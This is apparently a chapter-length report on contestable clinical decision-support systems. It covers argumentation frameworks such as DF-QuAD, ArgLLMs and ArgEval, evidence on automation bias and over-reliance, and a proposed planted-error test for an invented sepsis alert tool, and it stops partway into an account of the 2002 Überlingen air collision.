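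A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework represents a decision as a debate in which each argument has a numerical strength. It has four parts, ⟨*A*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, *τ*⟩. *A* is a finite set of arguments. *R*⁻ lists which arguments attack which, *R*⁺ lists which support which, and no pair can appear in both. The function *τ* gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the other arguments are considered.

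A formula then works out each argument's final strength. A common choice is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. An argument that nothing attacks or supports keeps its base score. For any other argument, DF-QuAD combines the strengths of its attackers, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, into a single attack:

*a* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂) … (1 − *v*ₙ).

It combines the supporters into a single support, *s*, in the same way, and uses 0 if there are none. An argument with base score *b* then has the final strength

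*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if *a* is greater than *s*, and

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) otherwise.

Suppose the invented tool also advises doctors whether to start antibiotics at once, and recommends it when the final strength is above 0.5. For the man of 44 with an asthma attack, "start antibiotics now" has a base score of 0.5. Two arguments support it: he is breathing fast (0.7), and his blood lactate is raised (0.7). Two attack it: asthma explains the fast breathing (0.6), and nobody has found a site of infection (0.5). The tool calculates:

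- attack: 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80
- support: 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91
- final strength: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.80) = 0.555

The tool therefore recommends antibiotics. His doctor has a breathing test that confirms the asthma attack, so she raises the first attacker to 0.8. She also knows that one of his asthma medicines can raise lactate, so she lowers that supporter to 0.6. The tool recalculates:

- attack: 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90
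- support: 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88
- final strength: 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.88) = 0.49

The advice is now to wait. Neither change alone would have reversed the advice, since the first gives 0.505 and the second 0.54. A colleague can see which numbers the doctor changed and dispute either one.

The formula treats every argument as a separate reason, so it can easily count one fact twice. If the list also included "his breathing rate is 28" as a third supporter with a score of 0.7, the corrected strength would rise from 0.49 to 0.532, and the tool would recommend antibiotics again. A doctor who checked only the numbers would miss this fault, so she also has to check whether two arguments are based on the same fact.

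The cut-off of 0.5 needs as much scrutiny as the 20 per cent threshold for alerts. An argument's strength is not a probability, so the hospital cannot derive the cut-off by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a needless treatment. It would have to choose one by testing the advice on past cases.

### Letting a language model write the arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents ArgLLMs, a method that uses language models to build argumentation frameworks. A model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and sometimes another pair for and against each of those. It then scores each argument, and DF-QuAD uses the scores to compute whether to accept the claim. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a true claim. When a user noticed a fallacy in the attacking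 argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, the system accepted the claim.

Freedman and colleagues prove that if a user of such a framework raises the score of an argument for the claim, or adds another such argument, the claim's strength cannot fall. Likewise, raising the score of an argument against the claim, or adding one, cannot increase the claim's strength. An argument that attacks an opposing argument counts as an argument for the claim. The effect of a correction is therefore more predictable than that of an objection typed into a chat window.

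The guarantee still allows a correction to have no effect. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 however strong the others are, so strengthening another attacker changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues point to a different formula, quadratic energy, that satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee. A hospital could also stop anyone from giving an argument a score of exactly 1.

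Having the models argue changed their accuracy only slightly. On 500 claims based on medical exam questions, GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time when asked directly and 83 per cent with the best version of ArgLLMs. On claims designed to catch common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini improved from 78 to 81 per cent. Larger models have since replaced both, so the comparison between methods matters more than the percentages.

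An ArgLLM writes new arguments for each claim, so a correction applies only to that claim. The doctor could explain about the asthma medicine today and have to explain it again tomorrow for another patient.

### One set of arguments for every patient

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed to make corrections last. A language model first reads the relevant guidelines and lists the possible decisions. For each decision, it writes arguments for and against, scores them, and states when each argument applies. For example, one argument against surgery for a brain tumour applies if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, a 0-to-100 rating of how well people manage daily life. The model also lists the facts these conditions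 depend on.

When a patient arrives, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the case description. The system removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, then uses the DF-QuAD method to score each option from the remaining arguments. Staff can correct the extracted facts for one patient, or change the shared arguments, scores, conditions and definitions for all patients.

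In the invented hospital, the doctor's point about lactate belongs in the shared arguments. The hospital could add "a recent dose of this medicine may explain the raised lactate" as an attack on the lactate argument that applies only to patients who have had the medicine. An attack with a score of 0.5 would cut the lactate argument from 0.7 to 0.35 for those patients and leave it at 0.7 for everyone else.

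Lowering the lactate score to 0.6 for all patients would be worse. Suppose raised lactate is another patient's only argument for antibiotics, and the only argument against them has a score of 0.65. Her result would fall from 0.525 to 0.475, and she would lose the recommendation even though she never took the medicine that prompted the change. Anyone can make a local correction at the bedside, but the hospital needs a procedure for approving global ones.

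### A test on treatments for brain tumours

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. ArgEval extracted 179 possible treatments from four clinical guidelines, and the researchers kept nine that were common enough to compare. They created 360 short descriptions of patients by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. An algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which gave 3,240 labels.

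The main measure was the label match rate. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a score matched "recommended" if it was between 0.5 and 1, "maybe recommended" between 0.25 and 0.75, and "not recommended" between 0 and 0.5. The ranges overlap to allow for clinical uncertainty, but if their end points count, a tool that scored everything at 0.5 would match every label. A second measure avoids much of this problem by comparing how the scores and the labels rank the nine treatments, with 1 meaning full agreement.

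The researchers compared ArgEval with a plain language model that read the guidelines and scored each treatment directly, and with a version of ArgLLMs adapted to choose among treatments. They used two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The last column of the table shows how much text the models processed, in millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model and method | Label match rate | Agreement on order | Tokens read / written (millions) |
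|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, plain | 0.8775 | 0.9578 | 16.95 / 6.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgLLMs (best match rate) | 0.8676 | 0.9629 | 80.41 / 19.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval variant chosen for correction | 0.8009 | 0.9654 | 1.20 / 0.62 |
| The same variant after correction | 0.8784 | 0.9775 | Not given |
| Qwen3-30B, plain | 0.8630 | 0.9527 | 17.83 / 5.44 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgEval (best match rate) | 0.8818 | 0.9771 | 2.65 / 1.38 |

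ArgEval needs little computation because the language model works through the guidelines once, not once for each patient and treatment. On gpt-oss-20b, the variant chosen for correction generated less than a tenth as many tokens as the plain model. But a mistake in the shared arguments affects every patient, and the results varied widely with small choices in the set-up. Before correction, the eight variants on gpt-oss-20b had match rates from 0.44 to 0.85. Dejl and colleagues tried guiding the model with a list of critical questions, such as whether a better alternative exists. This raised the rate from 0.69 to 0.80 in one variant and lowered it from 0.85 to 0.70 in another.

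The case study uses a variant deliberately chosen for its middling results and covers one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The system correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked a longer course and surgery above a suitable drug.

The arguments about the longer course were sensible. Two opposed it on the grounds that older patients usually do better with the shorter course, but four supporting arguments about patients in good general condition outweighed them. The researchers raised the scores of the opposing arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones until the result was just below 0.5. The error about surgery came from how the facts were extracted. ArgEval had a correct argument against operating near critical structures, but the language model had not inferred that a tumour in the thalamus met this condition. The researchers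 rewrote the definitions of two facts to make this clear.

These corrections, all prompted by one patient, raised the match rate from 0.8009 to 0.8784, which is about 250 more matching labels. Correcting shared arguments can therefore improve advice about other patients. The result is not evidence that ArgEval is more accurate than the plain model, which scored 0.8775, a difference of about three labels.

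The size of the gain depends partly on how the researchers built the test. A third of the 360 descriptions mention a tumour in the thalamus, and half are of patients aged 75 or 85, so a correction for one elderly patient with such a tumour was bound to affect many others. Real patients differ in many more ways. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same set of descriptions that included the corrected patient. A stronger test would divide the patients into two groups, let clinicians make corrections using the first, and measure the effect on the second. It would also count the advice that got worse, because the reported gain is a net figure.

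Another limitation is that an algorithm produced the labels from a few facts about each patient, so a system that matched them all would only have reproduced the algorithm. A hospital that already had such an algorithm could use it directly. ArgEval would be more useful where nobody has written one, but the hospital would then need clinicians to judge its advice on real cases.

No clinicians used ArgEval in the study, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work. We therefore don't know whether a busy doctor would find the faulty argument among six, or would make it worse. A hospital might also show the arguments without a recommendation, which would need user testing too. Toni also co-wrote the ArgLLMs paper and the position paper by Leofante and colleagues, so independent tests would be valuable.

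### Finding which numbers to change

A framework with fifty arguments is hard to correct by trial and error. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) developed a search that starts from the result a user wants. They also add a weight to each link between arguments. An argument's base score expresses how credible it is, and the weight expresses how relevant it is to the argument it attacks or supports. Separate weights would suit the case of the man with asthma, whose lactate reading is accurate but is weaker evidence of infection than usual. The doctor could keep the base score of 0.7 and reduce the weight of the link.

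The search changes one weight by a tiny amount, records how far the result moves, and repeats this for every weight. It then shifts all the weights to bring the result closer to the target, and starts again. Yin and colleagues prove that the weights can produce any result between the lowest and highest attainable values. On random networks of 10 to 100 arguments, the search always succeeded, though the target was always the midpoint of that range, which their proof shows to be attainable.

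In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead search for changes to base scores that would put several options in a chosen order. This is closer to what a doctor needs when a tool ranks treatments wrongly. They tested the search on random layered networks, with the options in the last layer. It succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of cases when it could change any score, 24 to 87 per cent when it could change only the middle layers, and 0 to 3 per cent when it could change only the first layer. Some failures may mean that no solution exists, and others that the search missed one. A hospital that protects some scores from editing should therefore expect that staff will sometimes be unable to get the result they want, and will need to add an argument or challenge the protected scores.

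In the original calculation for the man with asthma, changing the score of any one of the four supporting and attacking arguments could reverse the advice. The doctor could raise the score for asthma above 0.82, raise the score for the argument that nobody has found a site of infection above 0.775, or lower the score of either supporting argument below about 0.33. A search can find these thresholds, but it gives her no reason to believe that 0.83 is the right score for asthma.

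Searching backwards from the desired result is risky. In the ArgEval case study, the researchers had a clinical reason to strengthen the arguments about age, but they chose how much to strengthen them so that the result would fall below 0.5. If staff do this for every complaint, the scores will depend on who complained last. The hospital should first ask for the grounds of a challenge, and use the search only to see what difference the proposed change would make.

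### Comparing a decision with norms outside the model

Henin and Le Métayer consider ordinary explanations inadequate for contesting decisions. Their framework, Algocate, handles challenges without examining the model's internals. They require a justification to cite a norm independent of the algorithm and evidence that the norm applies to the case. In the invented hospital, a nurse might object that an alert was unnecessary because the patient had just climbed the stairs. The reply could cite the written criteria for suspected sepsis and the readings that met them. She could then dispute the readings or point to a norm that overrides the criteria.

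Algocate suits a supplier's black-box model, and it separates whether an output is right from how the model produced it. The main objection is that it needs a complete specification of the norms. If the hospital's criteria do not mention exercise, the written norms support the alert, and the nurse has no norm to cite for a sensible objection. An argumentation framework will have the same gap, but the nurse can propose the missing argument and see its effect at once. Algocate also judges the decision without repairing the model, so somebody still has to find the cause of a bad alert.

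### Whether the numbers are open to inspection

Dejl and colleagues describe ArgEval's explanations as faithful by construction, because the arguments shown on the screen produce the score. This is true of the final calculation, but a language model supplied the base scores, and the screen doesn't show why it gave the lactate argument 0.7 rather than 0.6. In the invented case, differences of that size determined whether the man received antibiotics.

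This is harder to check because Freedman and colleagues asked their models for a single percentage that reflects both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim, and did not ask for a reason. A doctor who sees 70 per cent cannot tell whether the score reflects uncertainty about the lactate reading or about its relevance. Asking for a reason would help only a little, since a model's stated reasoning may leave out what affected its answer. The models' output is also partly random, so the same argument might get a different score if it were scored again.

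Freedman and colleagues observe that scoring arguments is subjective and that people would probably disagree widely too. That is a fair defence of the models' accuracy, but people can explain a score to a committee and answer for it. Dejl and colleagues chose the simple method because earlier research had found that it outperformed more complex ones, but better performance does not show that anyone can justify the scores.

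The scores are therefore visible and editable, but not yet justified. Justifying them is easier in ArgEval, where they exist before any patient arrives, than in ArgLLMs, where someone would have to review them for every patient. If nine treatments had about six arguments each, a committee would have to review about 54 scores. It could base them on the quality of the evidence, for example by giving 0.8 to a finding from several trials and 0.4 to an expert opinion, and record its reasons. It could also have the language model score each argument twenty times and start with the arguments whose scores vary most.

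A model can also reason without numerical scores. *RAISON* (Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas, 2026) describes a platform on which experts state their options and preferences in ordinary language, and the software turns them into rules that compute the decision. In their example, a program that negotiates salaries refuses an offer close to the expected salary, but accepts it if planned rises would take the salary well above that level within two years. Anyone can dispute that exception without having to interpret a score. The developers promise "absolute reliability" in the system's reasoning, but this means only that it follows the rules correctly, and they report no evaluation. Rules like these also cannot express that several weak reasons together outweigh a strong one, unless somebody writes a rule for that combination.

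For the invented hospital, an argumentation framework would be a poor replacement for the sepsis risk score, because the alert threshold depends on calibrated probabilities. Staff should not edit the score's weights by hand, since a change that looks sensible for one ward could make the probabilities wrong on another. Engineers should instead refit the model and recheck its calibration. Arguments are better suited to the decision that follows an alert, where the guidelines contain reasons on both sides and the doctor has a few minutes to read them. A language model could draft those arguments from the guidelines, as long as the hospital's own clinicians set the arguments' scores and sign them.

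## Testing whether users catch the system's errors

Doctors and nurses can correct a faulty argument or dispute a wrong score only if they notice the error, however good the procedure for challenges is. The hospital therefore has to measure how often staff notice errors. It cannot work this out from the number of challenges it receives, because ten challenges in a month could mean that staff caught ten errors out of eleven or ten out of a hundred.

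A direct method is to plant known errors in the advice on practice cases. Testers count how many errors users detect, how many they dispute with a stated reason, and how many someone then corrects. They also count how often users reject correct advice, because a user who rejected all advice would detect every error.

### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation. Another cause is lack of time. For example, a nurse with two minutes for six patients may follow the tool's advice without checking it.

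One cause of under-reliance is "egocentric discounting", or giving advice too little weight because one prefers one's own opinion. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues describe this habit in people advised by other people in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*. The evidence on advice from algorithms is mixed. Some studies find that people trust it less than human advice, and others find that they trust it more.

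Overall accuracy can hide both problems. Suppose the invented hospital gives the same 100 practice cases to three groups of nurses. The sepsis tool is right in 90 cases and wrong in 10. The table shows how many cases the average nurse in each group decides correctly.

| Group | Correct where the tool is right (of 90) | Correct where the tool is wrong (of 10) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
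| Nurses without the tool | 72 | 6 | 78% |
| Nurses who see the tool's advice | 86 | 2 | 88% |
| Nurses who see the advice and an explanation | 88 | 1 | 89% |

The version with explanations has the highest overall accuracy, yet its users catch the fewest errors. Accuracy rises because the tool is usually right and the nurses follow it more often. A nurse who always followed it would be even more accurate, at 90 per cent.

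The rise in accuracy may not help patients. Suppose the tool's ten errors are all missed cases of sepsis, the nurses' mistakes in the other 90 cases are all needless calls to a doctor, and a missed case does four times as much harm as a needless call. Nurses without the tool make 18 needless calls and miss 4 cases, which adds up to 18 + 4 × 4 = 34 units of harm. Those who see the advice cause 4 + 8 × 4 = 36 units, and those who also see an explanation cause 2 + 9 × 4 = 38. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the tool with explanations improves accuracy by 11 percentage points, even though it increases harm from 34 units to 38.

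### Transparent models and explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common expectation that users spot a model's mistakes more easily if they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments.

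One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the model's formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

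The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The invented sepsis tool could use a similar warning for the patient on beta blockers, such as "pulse unusually low for a temperature of 39°C". Such warnings would work only for unusual combinations that the software can detect.

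The same participants also relied too little on the model. On ordinary apartments, those who had a model were more accurate than those without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions instead of adjusting them. On a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, people with a model were less accurate than people without one. As in the invented table, the model helped in ordinary cases and did harm in an unusual one.

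Explanations of individual recommendations have had similarly disappointing results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments in which online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Each version of the task had about 100 participants. For the reviews, the study used an AI system that was correct about 84 per cent of the time, to match the accuracy of people working alone. Earlier studies had often used systems much more accurate than their users, which left users little to add.

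On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the system's recommendation and its stated confidence they reached 89 per cent, better than either people or the system alone. Highlighting the words that most influenced the system did not change accuracy significantly (88 per cent), but it made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people given an explanation of the recommended answer did worse when the system was wrong. On the book reviews they did about 5 per cent better when it was wrong, perhaps because its errors there were easier to see.

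These participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could adjust how much they trusted the system. A nurse may never learn that she followed a wrong score, so errors could go unnoticed for longer on a ward. Online workers judging beer reviews are also a weak guide to how trained staff behave.

A study of specialists also found little extra benefit from explanations. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the conditions came in sequence, some of the improvement may have come from rereading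 the scans.

Asking users for their opinion would not reveal these problems. In the beer-review experiment, 70 per cent of participants who saw explanations written by experts found the AI useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were no more accurate. A hospital that used a questionnaire to choose between two screens could easily pick the one with which users catch fewer errors.

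### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Training and experience only partly protect clinicians from a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

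These effects are very large, but the figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the readers would have rated the same mammograms unaided. A deployed product may also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard et al., 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported that 226 saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

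*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* found that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their own baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. With a systematically biased model, their accuracy was 11.3 points below baseline, and explanations did not reduce the drop. This is stronger evidence for hospitals than the apartment experiments, because the participants were clinicians doing a medical task. However, they worked from written cases and could not go back to the bedside to check.

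*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model's output was biased, much of the benefit disappeared. The quality of the advice may therefore matter most for junior staff, and a test with only senior volunteers would miss this.

A randomised study from September 2026 shows why tests of whether users catch a system's errors need a comparison group. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. During some consultations, chosen at random, a language-model assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right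 one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it.

The researchers also examined the consultations in which the assistant's main suggestion was wrong. Doctors who saw the wrong suggestion gave it as their first diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of cases. Doctors who could not see it, because the software generated it in the background, made the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8 per cent. Much of the agreement with wrong advice was therefore not caused by the advice, since the cases were hard and misled both doctors and the software. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be over-reliance, and the study was too small to establish even that. Its results were compatible with doctors who saw the suggestion having anywhere from slightly lower odds of making the error to about five times the odds.

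The improvement in accuracy also needs confirmation. The doctors without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up, which favoured the assistant. The paper also lists the assistant's manufacturer among its author affiliations. Consultations took 10.7 per cent longer on average, and the doctors rated the assistant highly for usefulness.

None of these experiments tested ward nurses, emergency dispatchers or air traffic controllers at work. The hospital has good reason to expect over-reliance, but it needs its own measurements to know how much there is.

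### Asking for the user's judgement first

One possible remedy is to make users commit to a judgement before they see the advice. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, about 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments on their own, then saw the model and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who did not. Looking at each apartment first may have helped them notice the extra bathrooms.

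This evidence is indirect. The experiment had no group that saw the model before making an estimate, so its results have to be compared with those of earlier experiments. Participants in those experiments also had to guess what the model would predict, which may have fixed a high price in their minds. The researchers recommend testing the remedy directly.

Recording a first judgement has another advantage, because it shows how far the advice moved the user. Let *u*₁ be the user's first estimate, *m* the model's and *u*₂ the user's final one. The weight of advice is

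|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|.

If a nurse puts a patient's risk at 10 per cent, the tool gives 30 per cent and she settles on 25, she has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points towards the tool's figure, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 1 means she adopted the tool's figure, and 0 means she ignored it. Ideally, the weight is high when the tool is right and low when it is wrong. The same weight in both cases would suggest that she cannot tell when the tool is wrong.

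Users' first judgements may become less independent of the system over time. In a pilot, participants priced each apartment immediately before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those shown the simplest formula began to give first estimates closer to the model's predictions, probably because they had learned the formula. Nurses who have used the sepsis tool for months may likewise learn to anticipate its score. The hospital could check for this by comparing their first judgements with those of nurses who have never used the tool.

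On the invented ward, an alert should appear without waiting for the nurse to type her opinion. She could instead record "worried" or "not worried" at each routine round, before the screen shows the latest score. With 30 patients, six rounds a day and five seconds for each answer, this would take 15 minutes of nursing time a day. Her answers would also help with missed cases, because the screen could flag a patient she is worried about when the tool has not raised an alert.

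### Evidence for and against each option

Evaluative AI, which Miller proposed in 2023, makes no recommendation. The system presents several possible answers with the evidence for and against each, and the user decides. For the man with the asthma attack, it might list sepsis, asthma and dehydration. It would show his fast breathing and raised lactate as evidence for sepsis, and the absence of any site of infection as evidence against it.

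Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* that a recommendation followed by an explanation can fix users' attention on one answer, which they then accept or dismiss without enough thought. They note that only a handful of systems put the alternative, evaluative AI, into practice. One calculates how strongly each piece of evidence counts for or against each hypothesis, and another uses a language model to present both sides in conversation.

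Yin and colleagues propose using argumentation to score and rank the options. In their medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways gets 0.31. They stress that such a ranking is not a final decision, but a doctor in a hurry may still treat the top option as a recommendation, especially when there is no tie. To avoid this, a hospital could list the options alphabetically and hide the scores until the doctor has made a provisional choice.

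The proposal for evaluative AI is a position paper with no user trial. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* ran a related test of part of the idea, in which one version of the system highlighted evidence for both answers whenever its confidence was low. Participants became less likely to agree with the system when it was unsure, but their final decisions were no more accurate than with the confidence score alone. People who doubt a recommendation still have to work out the right answer. This was not a fair test of evaluative AI, because participants always saw a recommendation as well.

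It is also unclear whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, and how easily people find mistakes. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) lists both as open questions. Reading the evidence on three conditions could easily take several minutes, which is too long for a nurse who has to decide whether a patient needs help now.

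### What affected people want from a challenge

Patients and their families may also notice errors, but they should not have to. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Each read an invented letter that accused them of an illegal holiday let and mentioned that an AI system had helped detect it. Amsterdam had designed such a system but had not deployed it by January 2024.

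All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. A list of weighted factors, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, did not answer that. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one of them asked. People with little knowledge of AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked, because they could not see how to use the information. Those with experience of fairness in AI also wanted to question the model's data and development.

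Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, who could deal with cases the rules did not foresee. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, to make up for the organisation's advantage. They thought it would be more feasible to challenge the system itself as a group. Participants broadly agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job. A few wanted compensation for the time it took, and one wanted employees to contest the AI's result before sending the letter.

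Yurrita and colleagues warn that these findings may not apply outside public policy enforcement. All the participants had university degrees, and none was ill. The objection to doing the organisation's checking for it seems even stronger for a patient with sepsis, who has less chance of doing it. This is another reason to test staff before the tool is introduced.

The hospital should still test what families can do with the information they receive. Some participants admitted that they read the information sheet only because the interview required it. The hospital could send former patients and relatives an invented letter about a late alert. The letter would mention a blood test that the patient in the story never had. The hospital could then count how many recipients notice the mistake without prompting and how many can work out whom to contact.

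### A planted-error test for the sepsis tool

The hospital first has to decide what counts as an error. A false alarm is not necessarily one, because the 20 per cent threshold deliberately accepts many of them. A planted error should be a fault that changes the advice and that a nurse could discover from the information available to her. The invented test uses four:

- a mistyped temperature that raises a score from 15 to 24 per cent, although the paper chart shows the true reading
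- an alert that depends on a blood test which staff on that ward order for everyone
- no alert for a patient with an infection whose beta blockers keep his pulse low
- an alert that the tool suppresses because it mistakes routine antibiotics for treatment of sepsis.

If the screen shows explanations, the hospital can plant errors in those too. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the factors in an explanation and their contributions, asked experts to check that the results were not plausible by chance, and did not tell the clinicians that the explanations were faulty.

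Three clinicians from another hospital should agree on the right decision for each case beforehand, without seeing the tool's advice. The test must use practice records, since a false reading in a live record could harm a patient. Staff should know that some of the advice may be wrong, but not how much or where. This warning will make them more alert than usual, so they will probably perform somewhat better in the test than on the ward.

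A high error rate gives more data from fewer cases but may make users distrust everything the system produces. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial in which the AI's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 8 of 16 cases. A nurse who met that many errors on a ward would soon stop using the tool. The invented test gives each nurse 40 cases, with errors in four of them and none in the first ten.

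**Sample.** Eighty nurses take part, including new and experienced staff from day and night shifts. Half, chosen at random, see the tool's advice. The others see the same records without it, which shows how many of the errors nurses would make anyway. A useful third group could see the advice with its four errors corrected. *Trust or Verify?*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), is a trial protocol for measuring automation bias among doctors who use ChatGPT-4o. A report of the research, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the trial as comparing erroneous with error-free advice.

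If forty nurses each see four of the system's errors, the test gives 160 chances to detect one. Because answers from the same nurse tend to be alike, the 160 answers might give only as much information as about 100 independent ones. A detection rate of 80 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If nurses without the tool decided 80 per cent of these cases correctly and nurses with it only 62 per cent, the test would detect the difference about four times in five, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

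Each nurse works under time pressure, with 90 seconds for each case, so the test takes an hour. Testers interrupt her with phone calls and questions as often as she would be interrupted on the ward, and they hold some sessions at night. When she disputes an output, the challenge goes to a real nurse in charge, who has the usual fifteen minutes to confirm or correct the reading. The testers can then see whether errors that nurses detect go uncorrected. If nurses detect 130 errors, dispute 50 and get 45 corrected, the main problem is that they work around the tool without reporting its faults.

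**Pass mark.** The hospital should set this before the test and base it on the harms. Consider the patients about whom the tool is silent. Let *e* be the share of them who should have had an alert, *d* the share of those errors that nurses detect, and *r* the share of correct silences after which nurses call a doctor anyway. With *M* for the harm of a missed case and *F* for the harm of a needless call, the nurses' checks do more good than harm when

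*edM* > (1 − *e*)*rF*.

Suppose 2 per cent of the silences on the ward are wrong, nurses detect 80 per cent of those, and a missed case is four times as bad as a needless call. The left side is then 0.02 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.064 of a needless call for each patient, so the checks are worthwhile only if *r* is below 0.064/0.98, or about 6.5 per cent. The hospital might require nurses to detect at least 80 per cent of the planted errors and to reject no more than 5 per cent of correct silences. It needs a stricter limit for correct alerts, since each one that a nurse rejects may be a missed case. Nurses may detect a smaller share of errors on the ward, where errors would be rarer than in the test, so a narrow pass is weak evidence that the checks are worthwhile there.

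The hospital should add two conditions: nurses with the tool should detect at least as many of the errors as nurses without it, and at least 60 per cent of each kind. Otherwise, nurses could average 80 per cent because nearly everyone noticed the mistyped temperature, even if hardly anyone noticed the patient on beta blockers. If that happens, the hospital could add the warning about an unusually low pulse and repeat the test with new cases and different nurses.

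## Handling a challenge and changing the system safely

When a nurse notices an error in the system's advice, she has to know within seconds whether to follow it or use her own judgement. Somebody has to review the case and answer her within days. Over months, the hospital has to work out whether similar challenges point to a bad rule and, if so, change the rule without harming other patients.

### Seconds: whose judgement prevails

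On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft come dangerously close, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The BFU's official *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radar and TCAS data.

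Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich began to instruct the Tupolev's crew to descend. As he finished speaking, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official function on that flight, pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too.

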